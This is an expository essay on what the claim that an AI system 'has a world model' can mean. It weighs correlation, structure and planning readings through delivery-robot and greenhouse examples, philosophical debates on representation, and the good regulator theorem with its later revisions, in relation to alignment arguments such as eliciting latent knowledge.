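# Which notion of world model do alignment arguments require?

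## Three claims made with the phrase "has a world model"

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal representation of an environment that it acts in or makes predictions about. The idea is older than the field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Researchers now apply the term to robot controllers, video generators, game-playing programs and language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several definitions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that there is no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

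The disagreement matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Several alignment arguments start from the premise that a capable system has a world model, and draw conclusions about what engineers could read out of the system or change in it. People can mean three things by that premise. The *correlation claim*, the weakest, is that the system's states or behaviour carry information from which someone could predict or reconstruct facts about its environment. The *structure claim* is that the system contains parts whose relations mirror relations in the environment, and that changing those parts changes its behaviour in the matching way. The *planning claim* is that the system uses such a model to work out the consequences of possible actions, and chooses an action on that basis.

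### Three delivery robots

A hypothetical building has four rooms in a ring, which are, clockwise, the lobby, the office, the lab and the store. One door joins each room to the next. Parcels arrive in the lobby, and robots carry them to the lab and return empty to the lobby. Every robot has a sensor for the room it is in and a memory slot for its current destination. The building also sends a signal whenever a door opens or shuts.

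The table robot works from a table with four rows, one for each situation on its round. For example, one row sends it to the office when it is in the lobby with a parcel for the lab. The robot has nowhere to record the door signals.

The map robot stores a plan of the rooms and doors, updates it from the signals, and chooses its route from the plan by one fixed rule. It traces the ring clockwise on the plan from its current room to the destination. If every door on the way is open, it goes clockwise. Otherwise it goes anticlockwise.

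The search robot stores the same plan. It works out where each possible route leads and how many doors lie on it, then takes the shortest open route to the destination, going clockwise if there is a tie.

The lobby and the lab are opposite each other, so both routes between them pass through two doors. The search robot breaks the tie by going clockwise, so all three robots make the same round every day.

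Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has terms for this. The *state* is the situation of the environment at a given moment, here the room the robot is in. An *action* is something the robot can do: move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its action. The three policies agree on the daily round, although different mechanisms produce them.

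The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a as P_ss′(a). If the door between the office and the lab stuck one time in ten, a clockwise move from the office would lead to the lab with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in the office with probability 0.1. Shutting a door changes the transition function, and the plan of doors in the map robot's memory is in effect a record of that function.

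An agent's *regret* is how far its performance falls short of the best possible on the same task. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, normalises it as 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability any policy could reach. If the best possible robot delivered 95 per cent of parcels on time and another delivered 76 per cent, the weaker robot's regret would be 1 − 0.76/0.95, or 0.2. All three robots have zero regret on the daily round, but their regret differs on other tasks.

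### Where the robots come apart

| | Table robot | Map robot | Search robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads the memory | Recovers the layout | Recovers the layout | Recovers the layout |
| The engineer deletes the office–lab door from the memory | Finds no such entry to delete | Robot goes by the store | Robot goes by the store |
| Someone shuts the real office–lab door | Stops in the office | Goes by the store | Goes by the store |
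| Someone shuts the lobby–store door as well | Stops in the office | Drives up to the shut store door | Finds no route and stays in the lobby |
| All doors are open, and a parcel in the lobby is for the store | Has no line for this and stands still | Goes clockwise through three doors | Goes anticlockwise through one door |

The correlation claim requires only that the layout can be read out of the robot's memory, and it is true of all three robots. Each of the table's four lines sends the robot through a different door, so an observer can work out the whole ring from them, although nothing in the table stands for a door. An observer without access to the memory could learn the same layout by following the robot for one round.

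The edit illustrates the structure claim. In the map robot, one deletion changes what the robot does in both the lobby and the office, and both changes are what a real closure would require. The nearest equivalent in the table is to rewrite the office line as "go back to the lobby", but the lobby line still sends the robot to the office, so it shuttles between the two rooms. The engineer also has to rewrite the lobby line and add a line for the store, working out unaided what both should contain.

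The structure claim should specify which part of the world the system models. If the engineer overwrites the table robot's room reading with "office" while the robot stands in the lobby, the robot acts as though it were in the office. Its memory therefore holds a representation of its location that guides its actions, but no representation of how the rooms connect.

Shutting the office–lab door doesn't distinguish the map robot from the search robot, because the map robot's fixed rule happens to cover that case. A tester who tried only this change would conclude that both robots plan. The rule doesn't cover the other two changes. When the parcel is for the store, the map robot takes the long way round because it never compares routes, while the search robot works out both routes and picks the shorter one.

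### The logical order of the claims

The planning claim implies the structure claim, because planning in this sense uses a structured model. The structure claim implies the correlation claim, because anyone who can inspect parts that mirror the environment can reconstruct what they mirror. Neither converse is true, because the map robot has the structure but doesn't plan, and the table robot carries information about the layout without any structure that mirrors it.

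Suppose the manufacturer had also stored a scanned floor plan in the table robot's memory and connected it to nothing. An engineer could read the plan out perfectly, but editing it would not change the robot's behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the same possibility in a neural network, where one part of the internal state may contain a model of the world while the rest of the computation uses only the other part. The structure claim excludes such unused models by requiring an effect on behaviour. Whether calling this causal organisation a "model" states any further fact is a separate question. On a *deflationary reading*, the word is only a convenient description.

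### Tests for trained networks

Training adjusts a neural network's weights without anyone writing a map into the network by hand. Any structure that results has to appear in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

The usual test of the correlation claim is decoding. Researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen variable from the activations, and check its predictions on new cases. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes successful probes as evidence that the internal states of language models carry information about the world. It is less clear what else they show, as Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, and a complex probe may pick up features that the network never uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information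 that the network could be using.

Li and colleagues turn the logic of probing into a definition. They split a network into an early part f₁, which turns input into internal activations, and a later part f₂, which turns those activations into output. An observation function α, such as a camera, turns the world into input. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, typically a linear one, reads the model off the activations so that

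φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where φ₁ is the function that takes the world directly to the simplified model. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. One can get from the real living room to the robot's place on a floor plan directly, or by way of the camera, the early part of the network and the readout g, and the two ways must give the same answer. They add a safeguard: a model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could have read it straight from the input. The delivery robots' room readings would fail this condition, because the sensor supplies the room ready-made.

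Testing the structure claim requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a system's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues describe an early case from 2017. Researchers had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. This shows that the network used the information, but it is weak evidence of structure because one number for sentiment has few relations to mirror. *Language Models as Models of Language* adds a check for error. If moving the internal state closer to the truth improves performance, the original state was misrepresenting something. For example, if the search robot's plan wrongly showed the lobby–store door as shut, a parcel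 for the store would pass through three doors, and correcting the plan would cut the trip to one.

To test the planning claim, researchers change the dynamics or the goal and check whether the choice of action changes to suit. The result can depend on which changes they make, as the map robot's success with one shut door showed. A large enough lookup table could also pass. This building has four rooms, three possible destinations from each, and sixteen combinations of open and shut doors, so a 192-line table that received the door signals would match the search robot everywhere in it. Li and colleagues decline to infer a world model from accuracy for a similar reason. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves, and they see no use in crediting it with a model of the game. The lookup-table objection is weaker for larger buildings, since forty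 doors allow more than a trillion combinations. But a cleverer fixed rule could still pass, so behavioural evidence for planning is stronger when interventions on the internal state support it.

### A model of the present state or a model of what happens next

A second ambiguity affects all three claims. Some authors call a representation of the present state a world model, while others reserve the term for something that predicts the next state. A chess diagram is a model of the first kind, because it shows where the pieces are but not how they can move.

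Li and colleagues choose the present state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Richens and colleagues draw the same line and stand on the other side of it. They set aside the use of "world model" for representations of state alone, and define one as any approximation P̂_ss′(a) of the transition function whose error stays within a bound ε:

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ ε.

The survey *World Models* (2026) also defines a world model in terms of dynamics, as a learned representation of them that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats state and dynamics as separate components of a world model. The Shanghai team finds both usages in the literature, one about understanding the present situation and the other about predicting the future, and argues that for physical systems understanding should come first.

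Mitchell reports a finer scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who orders models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system can show which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where the planets will stand relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The scale covers what someone could find out with a model, but does not cover whether the system containing the model uses it to choose actions. Popular accounts often combine the two. Quanta Magazine describes a world model as a representation that an AI carries around inside itself, like a snow globe, and says in the next sentence that the system uses it to evaluate decisions.

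Planning needs both a model of the present state and a model of how actions change it. The search robot must represent which room it is in and predict which room each move would lead to. A network may lack the second model even if a probe can read the present state from it, and a video generator can predict the next frame well without choosing any actions.

### Four families of alignment argument

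Four families of alignment argument rest on one or another of these claims. *Selection theorems* have the form "any system that performs well enough on these tasks must have this property". *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed them as a research programme for understanding agents, and Richens and colleagues have since proved one about world models. A second family proposes retargeting a learned *search*, which is a process that generates or compares candidate plans against a target and returns one that meets it. Engineers would find such a process inside a trained system and give it a target they choose. Work on eliciting latent knowledge aims to make a system report what its internal states contain about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot check for themselves. Proposals for reading an agent's goals from its internals aim to find the part of the system that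 represents the outcome it pursues, so that people can examine that outcome before the agent brings it about.

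## Deflationary readings of models and representations

Each of the four families describes a machine's internal states as being about something, such as a building, a target or a fact that overseers cannot check. Philosophers of cognitive science disagree about what makes such a description true. They distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical state or structure that has effects, from its *content*, what it represents as true. In the map robot, the memory entry for the office–lab door is a vehicle, and its content is that the door is open. Some deflationary readings concern only the content, while others also concern the vehicle.

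### Content as a gloss

In a Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan claims that no special relation ties a mental state to what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, an earlier chapter, she describes it with two mappings. A realisation function, f_R, picks out the machine's working states from its physical details, and an interpretation function, f_I, assigns a number to each. The machine adds if states s₁ and s₂ always cause it to enter a state s₃ for which

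f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂).

For example, if the first two states stand for 2 and 3, the third stands for 5. Egan sees little point in asking whether such a machine really represents numbers. The mapping is a compact description of the machine's causal organisation, and it is correct if the states cause one another in the pattern it describes.

For Egan, a complete theory of an animal's vision specifies the function that the visual system computes and the algorithm and structures that compute it. It also has an *ecological component*, which consists of general facts about the animal's normal surroundings, including which outside conditions reliably accompany which internal states. Together these explain why the animal succeeds. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly is a gloss added to this already complete theory. The gloss connects the mechanism with the ability that scientists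 set out to explain, and lets them classify each run of the mechanism as accurate or mistaken.

A frog, for instance, has an internal state that makes it flick out its tongue. That state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment might say that the state represents a fly, while one who studies how the visual system works might prefer "small dark moving thing". What counts as an error depends on which description is used. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, it has misrepresented the speck under the first description but not under the second.

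The same question arises for the map robot. Suppose a faulty signal from the building indicates that the office–lab door is open when it is shut. The robot records the door as open and drives to the office, where the shut door stops it. We can describe its memory as holding either a falsehood about the door or an accurate record of the signal. On Egan's view, the causal account of the robot's behavior is complete without choosing between these descriptions.

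Critics have challenged both halves of this position. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that a state can represent something even if nobody can specify exactly what, and that facts about the mechanism and its environment rule out many glosses. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that the vehicle is no more secure than the content. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a variable they already take to be the content, such as the onset of a cue. They then revise both together, and may come to identify the vehicle with a population of cells instead of a single cell. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to treat both as matters of convenience or both as real.

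Researchers who train a probe on a neural network also choose which variable to look for, so the worry applies to them too. But the worry concerns how they find a vehicle, the part of the network that carries the representation. Once they have identified a part, the effects of changing it do not depend on why they looked there.

### Attribution as prediction

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, then predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that the patterns behind these successful predictions are objective. Egan cites the book as an example of interpretivism and distinguishes her own view from it, because she holds that representational vehicles have their causal roles whether or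 not anyone interprets them.

A visitor could take this stance toward all three delivery robots, assuming that each one wants to get parcels to the lab and knows the way, and would predict the daily round without error. The assumption works just as well for the table robot, so the accuracy of these predictions gives an engineer no reason to expect an editable plan inside. Success on the tests with shut doors would not be a reason either, as the 192-line table showed.

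Researchers on the *free energy principle* also disagree about whether a model belongs to the system or to the person describing it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed this mathematical framework to describe systems that maintain themselves in a changing environment. Under this framework, any such system has to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Many of its users describe an organism as using a model of its surroundings to infer the hidden causes of its sensory states.

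*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the confusion to a mathematical tool called the *Markov blanket*. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it. In the paper's example, a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket around "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about the movement when a neighbour phones to report the alarm.

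The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for this kind of reasoning, and a statistician can use them without supposing that they physically exist in the house. Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a blanket as the physical boundary between an organism and its environment, because the blanket depends on which network the modeller draws. A network for the knee-jerk reflex can place the doctor's hammer in the blanket around the patient's motor command, and on that reading the hammer would be part of the patient's boundary.

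They keep this separate from the question of whether organisms really have models or are only usefully described as if they did, since the mathematics is compatible with either answer. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that there is a continuum between the instrumental and ontological uses of blankets, which a sharp distinction neglects. A successful description is still weak evidence that a system contains a model. Researchers have described even the Watt governor, whose spinning arms rise and close a valve when a steam engine runs too fast, as a minimiser of free energy. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that control theory's criteria for an "internal model" also fit systems that have none.

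### Causal relays and robots without maps

Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, applies a stricter test, the job description challenge. A state passes only if it does something as a representation that it would not do as a mere link in a causal chain. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, explains the argument with Ramsey's example of a gun. The firing pin moves forward when someone pulls the trigger, so its position is good evidence about the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because it moves this way. But calling the pin a causal relay explains everything it does, and adding that it represents the trigger explains nothing more. Ramsey draws the same conclusion about the cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists call edge detectors.

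An internal model passes Ramsey's test. If a system reasons about the world using a structure that stands in for it, we cannot understand why the reasoning succeeds unless we take parts of the structure to represent parts of the world. By this standard, the table robot's room reading is only a relay that selects a line of the table, while the map robot's plan is a good candidate for a representation.

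Ramsey finds such models only in classical theories, which treat thinking as computation over symbols, and concludes that most of cognitive science is not justified in positing representations. Sprevak sees no reason for the restriction, since neuroscientists also explain success with internal models, and an edge detector can count as a representation because it is part of one. Egan rejects the test itself, arguing that a scientific explanation of representation has to end in things that look like mere causal relays, just as biochemistry explained life without finding a life force.

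In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and advised against building models into robots. "It is better to use the world as its own model," he wrote. Egan, who quotes this passage, adds that despite the rhetoric, Brooks was objecting to general-purpose representations of the environment and to separate, explicit representations of goals, rather than to representations in general.

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, describes the DidaBots, simple robots of the 1990s that gather cubes into clusters without a map or any other record of where the cubes are. A DidaBot turns away from any cube it senses at its side. It cannot sense what is straight ahead, so it runs into cubes there and pushes them along. When it senses another cube at its side, it turns away and leaves the pushed cube close by, and clusters form as this repeats.

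Egan offers an interpretation of what it means to say that a system has a model, whereas Brooks makes a claim about mechanisms that one can check by inspecting the machine. Anyone who infers a model from competence alone has to rule out cases like the DidaBots, whatever account of content they accept.

### Structure that the system exploits

Realists about representation look for something stronger than correlation. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual definition of a structural correspondence. Take a set of internal states with a relation V between them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H. The two correspond if a function f maps the states onto the things so that, for every pair of states,

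V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In the map robot, the relation V holds between two room entries when the plan links them by an open door, and the relation H holds between two rooms when an open door joins them. Such correspondences are easy to find, and Sprevak mentions one between the letters of a car's registration and those of a dog's name. Realists therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence.

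Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, give this requirement a causal meaning. They adopt an account of causation on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening to change X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between an internal structure and its target, and Y is the system's success at its task. Their example is the map that a rat seems to have in its hippocampus, where the tendency of cells to fire together mirrors the distances between places. If experimenters could distort this map, the rat should find food in a familiar maze less often, in proportion to the distortion.

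Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that changing the rat's map changes what the rat does, but whether the rat then succeeds also depends on the maze. This is their answer to the objection that the map alone must be the cause, since the experimenters change nothing else. The same is true of the map robot. Suppose an engineer marks the office–lab door as open in its memory. With that same entry, the robot delivers the parcel if the real door is open and gets stuck in the office if it is shut, so the outcome depends on whether the entry matches the building.

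This reply establishes more about structure than about content. Egan's ecological component already includes relations between internal states and surroundings, so she can agree that a better match brings more success. A realist might add that the robot's entry must be about the door rather than the signal, because deliveries depend on the match with the door. This argument uses delivery as the measure of success, and an engineer repairing the signal receiver might choose a different measure. Shea responds to a related charge in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Shea's account of content also relies on exploited correspondence, and Egan argues that it contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves contents with nothing to explain.

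Facchin objects that simple detectors meet the realists' standard too. A thermostat contains a metal strip that lengthens as the room warms, so the order of its lengths mirrors the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think the thermostat doesn't depend on that similarity, because it would still work with the lengths scrambled, provided that each length switched the furnace correctly. Facchin argues that the thermostat does depend on a similarity in timing. The strip's states have to follow one another as the temperatures do, or the furnace will switch at the wrong moment.

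Facchin then imagines a smoke alarm for a building where fires leave heavy fumes near the floor, out of reach of the detector on the ceiling. A capacitor charges while the fire burns, then keeps the alarm ringing until the charge runs out. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge tracks the fumes even though the capacitor never touches them. Facchin adds a timer and a heat sensor that cancel false alarms. The capacitor now meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions for a structural representation: it resembles its target, the system exploits the resemblance, it works without contact with the target, and the system can detect its errors. Because the capacitor still functions only as a battery, Facchin concludes that the conditions do not pick out representations.

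Artiga thinks that the two sides probably mean different things by "exploiting structure". Some crickets have a cell that switches on when a bat's ultrasound reaches them. The cricket uses each state of the cell but never the relation between the states, whereas a traveller from Paris to Berlin uses the relations between the dots on a map. If exploiting structure means using relations, the cricket does not exploit the structure of its detector.

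Facchin's example of order in time does not remove this difference, because disturbing that order would make the strip wrong about the temperature at some moment. In the map robot, an engineer can delete the link between two rooms while every room reading stays correct. The structure claim is about relations like this link, which someone can change without making any individual reading wrong. Artiga doubts, however, that even the stricter notion identifies what makes something a representation.

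### Deflating content and deflating structure

The two sides can agree about what the thermostat, the smoke alarm and the map robot would do under any change, and still disagree about which of them contain representations. Someone with a deflationary view of content can therefore accept every fact about interventions. Deleting the office–lab door from the map robot's memory makes it go via the store, and overwriting its destination with "store" sends it to the store, whether or not the door entry refers to the door. The claims about correlation, structure and planning still hold, because none of them depends on what a state refers to.

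A stronger deflationary reading also covers claims about internal structure. On this reading, to say that a robot contains a plan is only a convenient way to summarise its behaviour, and there may be no part that an engineer could edit. An argument that relies on engineers finding the model and changing it would then lose its premise. Experiments can count against this reading, because a system that passes the editing test does have the structure. The same experiment cannot settle whether the entry refers to the door or to the signal, since both interpretations fit the results.

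Deflationary readings are a bigger problem for arguments that depend on reference. Suppose overseers cannot see the office–lab door and want the robot to tell them whether it is shut. They may need only a state in the robot that still matches the door when the signal fails. Whether the robot has one is a question about correlations under different conditions, so someone who deflates content can accept the answer. But suppose the overseers argue that an honest robot would report what it believes about the door. If the signal fails and the robot reports "open", it has either made an honest mistake about the door or correctly described the signal. Which it has done depends on what the robot's entry refers to, and for Egan that depends partly on what the overseers are trying to explain.

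## The good regulator theorem

If every competent system had to contain a model, researchers could infer from a system's competence that it has a model, without inspecting its internals. The best-known early attempt to prove that competence requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) claimed that controlling a system well requires modeling it. They concluded that the brain "must" model its environment and that this was no longer in question.

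By 2024 the paper had more than 1,700 citations, and many citing authors assume it proves what its title claims, though the proof establishes much less. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of theories that treat the mind as computation, denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness but still treats it as proof that regulation requires an internal model.

### The setup

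The theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which the other two fix between them through a function ψ, so that Z = ψ(R, S). In a hypothetical greenhouse, S is the weather, R is what the controller does about it, and Z is the temperature inside at noon:

| | Cold day | Mild, overcast day | Hot, sunny day |
|---|---|---|---|
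| Heater on | 20° | 25° | 30° |
| Do nothing | 15° | 20° | 25° |
| Blinds down | 15° | 20° | 20° |

Each state occurs with a fixed probability, here one third. A regulator is a policy p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

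The theorem judges a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes, so a regulator can count as good when its outcomes are predictable but bad. Alex Turner gives an example in a comment on John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). If a regulator fights litter, it succeeds on some days and fails on others, so the entropy is above zero. If it does nothing, the streets are full of trash every day, the entropy is zero, and the regulator counts as good. Conant and Ashby began with a more natural criterion, that the outcome should always fall within a set of good ones, but chose entropy for the proof.

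### The proof

The main step is a lemma that under an optimal regulator, each state leads to only one outcome. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common as z₂ overall. If the regulator took the first action more often and the second less often, z₁ would become more likely and z₂ less likely by the same amount, which always lowers entropy. So the original regulator was not optimal.

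For example, suppose the greenhouse controller tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to turn on the heater, does nothing on mild days and lowers the blinds on hot ones. The temperature is 20° with probability 5/6 and 15° with probability 1/6, so its entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the controller instead always turns on the heater on cold days, every day ends at 20° and the entropy falls to zero. The probabilities 5/6 and 1/6 come from a worked example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

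The lemma still allows some randomness. On a mild day the controller could choose at random between doing nothing and lowering the blinds, because both give 20°. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. They pick one of the equivalent actions and always use it, which leaves H(Z) unchanged. Doing this for every state makes the action a function of the state, R = h(S), which completes the proof.

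It follows that at least one optimal regulator is a deterministic function of S, and that any optimal regulator that is not such a function contains unnecessary randomness. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful. Thobani adds that a regulator without noise is not always the simplest to build.

### What the mapping leaves out

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h". In the abstract they use the stronger word "isomorphic", which normally describes a correspondence that preserves structure and works in both directions. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) objects that under Conant and Ashby's definition a constant function is isomorphic to anything.

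The greenhouse has two optimal regulators without randomness. Both turn on the heater on cold days and lower the blinds on hot ones, but on mild days one does nothing and the other lowers the blinds. An observer can always tell the weather from the first regulator's actions, but can't tell mild days from hot ones by watching the second, and so gets only about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the weather. Watching the controller that tosses a coin on mild days gives about 1.13 bits, so removing the "unnecessary complexity" can also remove information about the system.

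In other cases no information is left. Suppose a second greenhouse has a groundwater pump that keeps the inside at 20° in all three kinds of weather. The heater alone would give 25°, 30° or 35°, and the blinds alone 10°, 15° or 25°. The only regulator that reduces the entropy of the temperature to zero runs the pump every day. Its action is a deterministic function of the weather, as the theorem requires, but the function is constant, so an observer can't infer the weather from it. Thobani's example is a golfer on ground that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at the same arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees, wherever the hole is.

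The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state exactly, since it chooses a policy p(R|S) directly. Wentworth points out that a regulator that merely copied S to its output would count as a model of S. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between the three delivery robots, because the same function h, written out in the table robot's four lines, describes all of them on the daily round.

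### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. The regulator now sees some evidence X about the state, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best choice for each observation then doesn't depend on what the regulator does after other observations, whereas it can when the goal is to minimise entropy. For example, if cold days could end at 15° or 20°, while mild days always ended at 15° and hot days at 20°, a regulator minimising entropy would steer cold days towards whichever temperature was already more common. Its best policy would depend on how often each kind of weather occurs, although *A Straightforward Explanation* claims that these probabilities never affect the best policy.

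An optimal regulator with no needless variation then acts as if it had worked out the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the evidence, and chosen based on that alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to entropy and notes that the result is behavioural, meaning that it restricts what the regulator does with its inputs but not how the regulator works inside.

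Wentworth splits the information into two rounds to reach a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary, M. It then receives a second message, Y, which specifies its goal, and must choose its action from M and Y alone.

Suppose a greenhouse controller takes a reading in the evening and then loses contact with its sensors. At midnight the owner tells it whether the greenhouse holds tomatoes or lettuces. Heating costs £7 a night, and without heating, a frost destroys £14 worth of tomatoes or £10 worth of lettuces. Heating is therefore worthwhile for tomatoes if the chance of frost is above 50 per cent, and for lettuces if it is above 70 per cent.

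| Evening reading | Chance of frost | Tomatoes | Lettuces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 80% | Heat | Heat |
| North wind | 80% | Heat | Heat |
| Thin cloud | 60% | Heat | Don't heat |
| Thick cloud | 10% | Don't heat | Don't heat |

If the owner grew only tomatoes, the controller would need only two memory values, "heat" and "don't heat". With both crops it needs three, because lettuce requires a different action under thin cloud than under a clear sky. It never needs four, because a clear sky and a north wind require the same action whatever the crop. The three values correspond exactly to the three posteriors.

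The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations x and x′ give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem after either one, so the smallest adequate memory does not distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, and some goal calls for different actions under the two, the memory has to keep them apart. Hence

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The result depends mainly on the assumption about goals. Wentworth calls a set of goals sufficiently rich if, whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, at least one goal has a different best action under each. Tomatoes and lettuces are rich enough for the readings in the table. But if a fifth reading meant a 90 per cent chance of frost, the controller could store it under the same value as 80 per cent, unless the owner also grew a crop with a threshold between the two. The result also depends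 on the assumption that the controller uses as little memory as possible, because a controller that kept a full log of the evening's readings would do equally well.

This is also where objectors find the result trivial. If every difference between posteriors changes some best action, it follows almost immediately that an optimal regulator must preserve those differences. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats such theorems as corollaries of the known fact that a probability distribution is the smallest summary of the evidence about an outcome. It adds that modelling the utility is enough for a single goal. Wentworth replied that he fully agreed about the original theorem and at least somewhat about his own.

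A theorem with an easy proof can still be useful if its premises hold in interesting cases. Readers of Wentworth's post suggested trained neural networks as one such case, with the training data as X, the weights as M and each new test input as Y. Wentworth thought this was basically right, provided the variables are set up carefully. But the theorem requires optimal decisions and the least possible memory, whereas trained networks make mistakes and can memorise individual training examples that no later task requires.

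Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, doesn't assume optimal performance. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and says that the regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest description of the world's program. He measures regulation by how many bits shorter the description of the outcomes becomes when the regulator is switched on. If the two programs share fewer bits than this, each missing bit halves his upper bound on the probability of that pair of programs. But the probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs, and the two programs can still share little information. The controller that always runs the pump has a very short program, so it can share only a few bits with any other program, yet it holds the temperature at 20° through years of changing weather.

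### Beliefs that an observer can always attribute

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that many simple artificial agents perform tasks with no apparent model. They look for a sense of "has a model" in which the theorem is true of every good regulator, including these agents.

In their setup, an agent with internal states x interacts with an environment with states y. An observer decides which pairs (x, y) count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set K of good pairs that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in each state x, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

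B(x) = { y : (x, y) is in K }.

To count as beliefs, these should change sensibly as evidence arrives. Suppose the agent acts, receives a sensor reading and moves from state x to state x′. If the environment was in B(x), the action and the reading determine which states it could be in now. Virgo and colleagues require B(x′) to contain all of these states. It may also contain others, because they allow the agent to forget.

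The requirement is met because agent and environment never leave K. If y is in B(x), then (x, y) is in K, so the next pair (x′, y′) is also in K, and y′ is in B(x′). The argument also works in reverse. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met.

The theorem has no exceptions because the beliefs can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and so only ever one belief, that the door's state is acceptable and will remain so. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with the evidence as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The theorem covers both, but Virgo and colleagues doubt that the doorstop's beliefs should be taken seriously. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical advice that the designer of a regulator should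 always begin by building a model.

This theorem is deflationary, because saying that the agent has these beliefs adds nothing to saying that the agent and environment stay in K. The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the goal is and which set K to use, and different choices give different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues, who build on Dennett's intentional stance, still hold, as he does, that the patterns that permit an interpretation are real.

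### Which claims the theorems establish

Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish even the correlation claim. The regulator's action identifies the system's state only if h sends every state to a different action, but the theorem also allows h to be constant, as it is for the controller that runs the pump.

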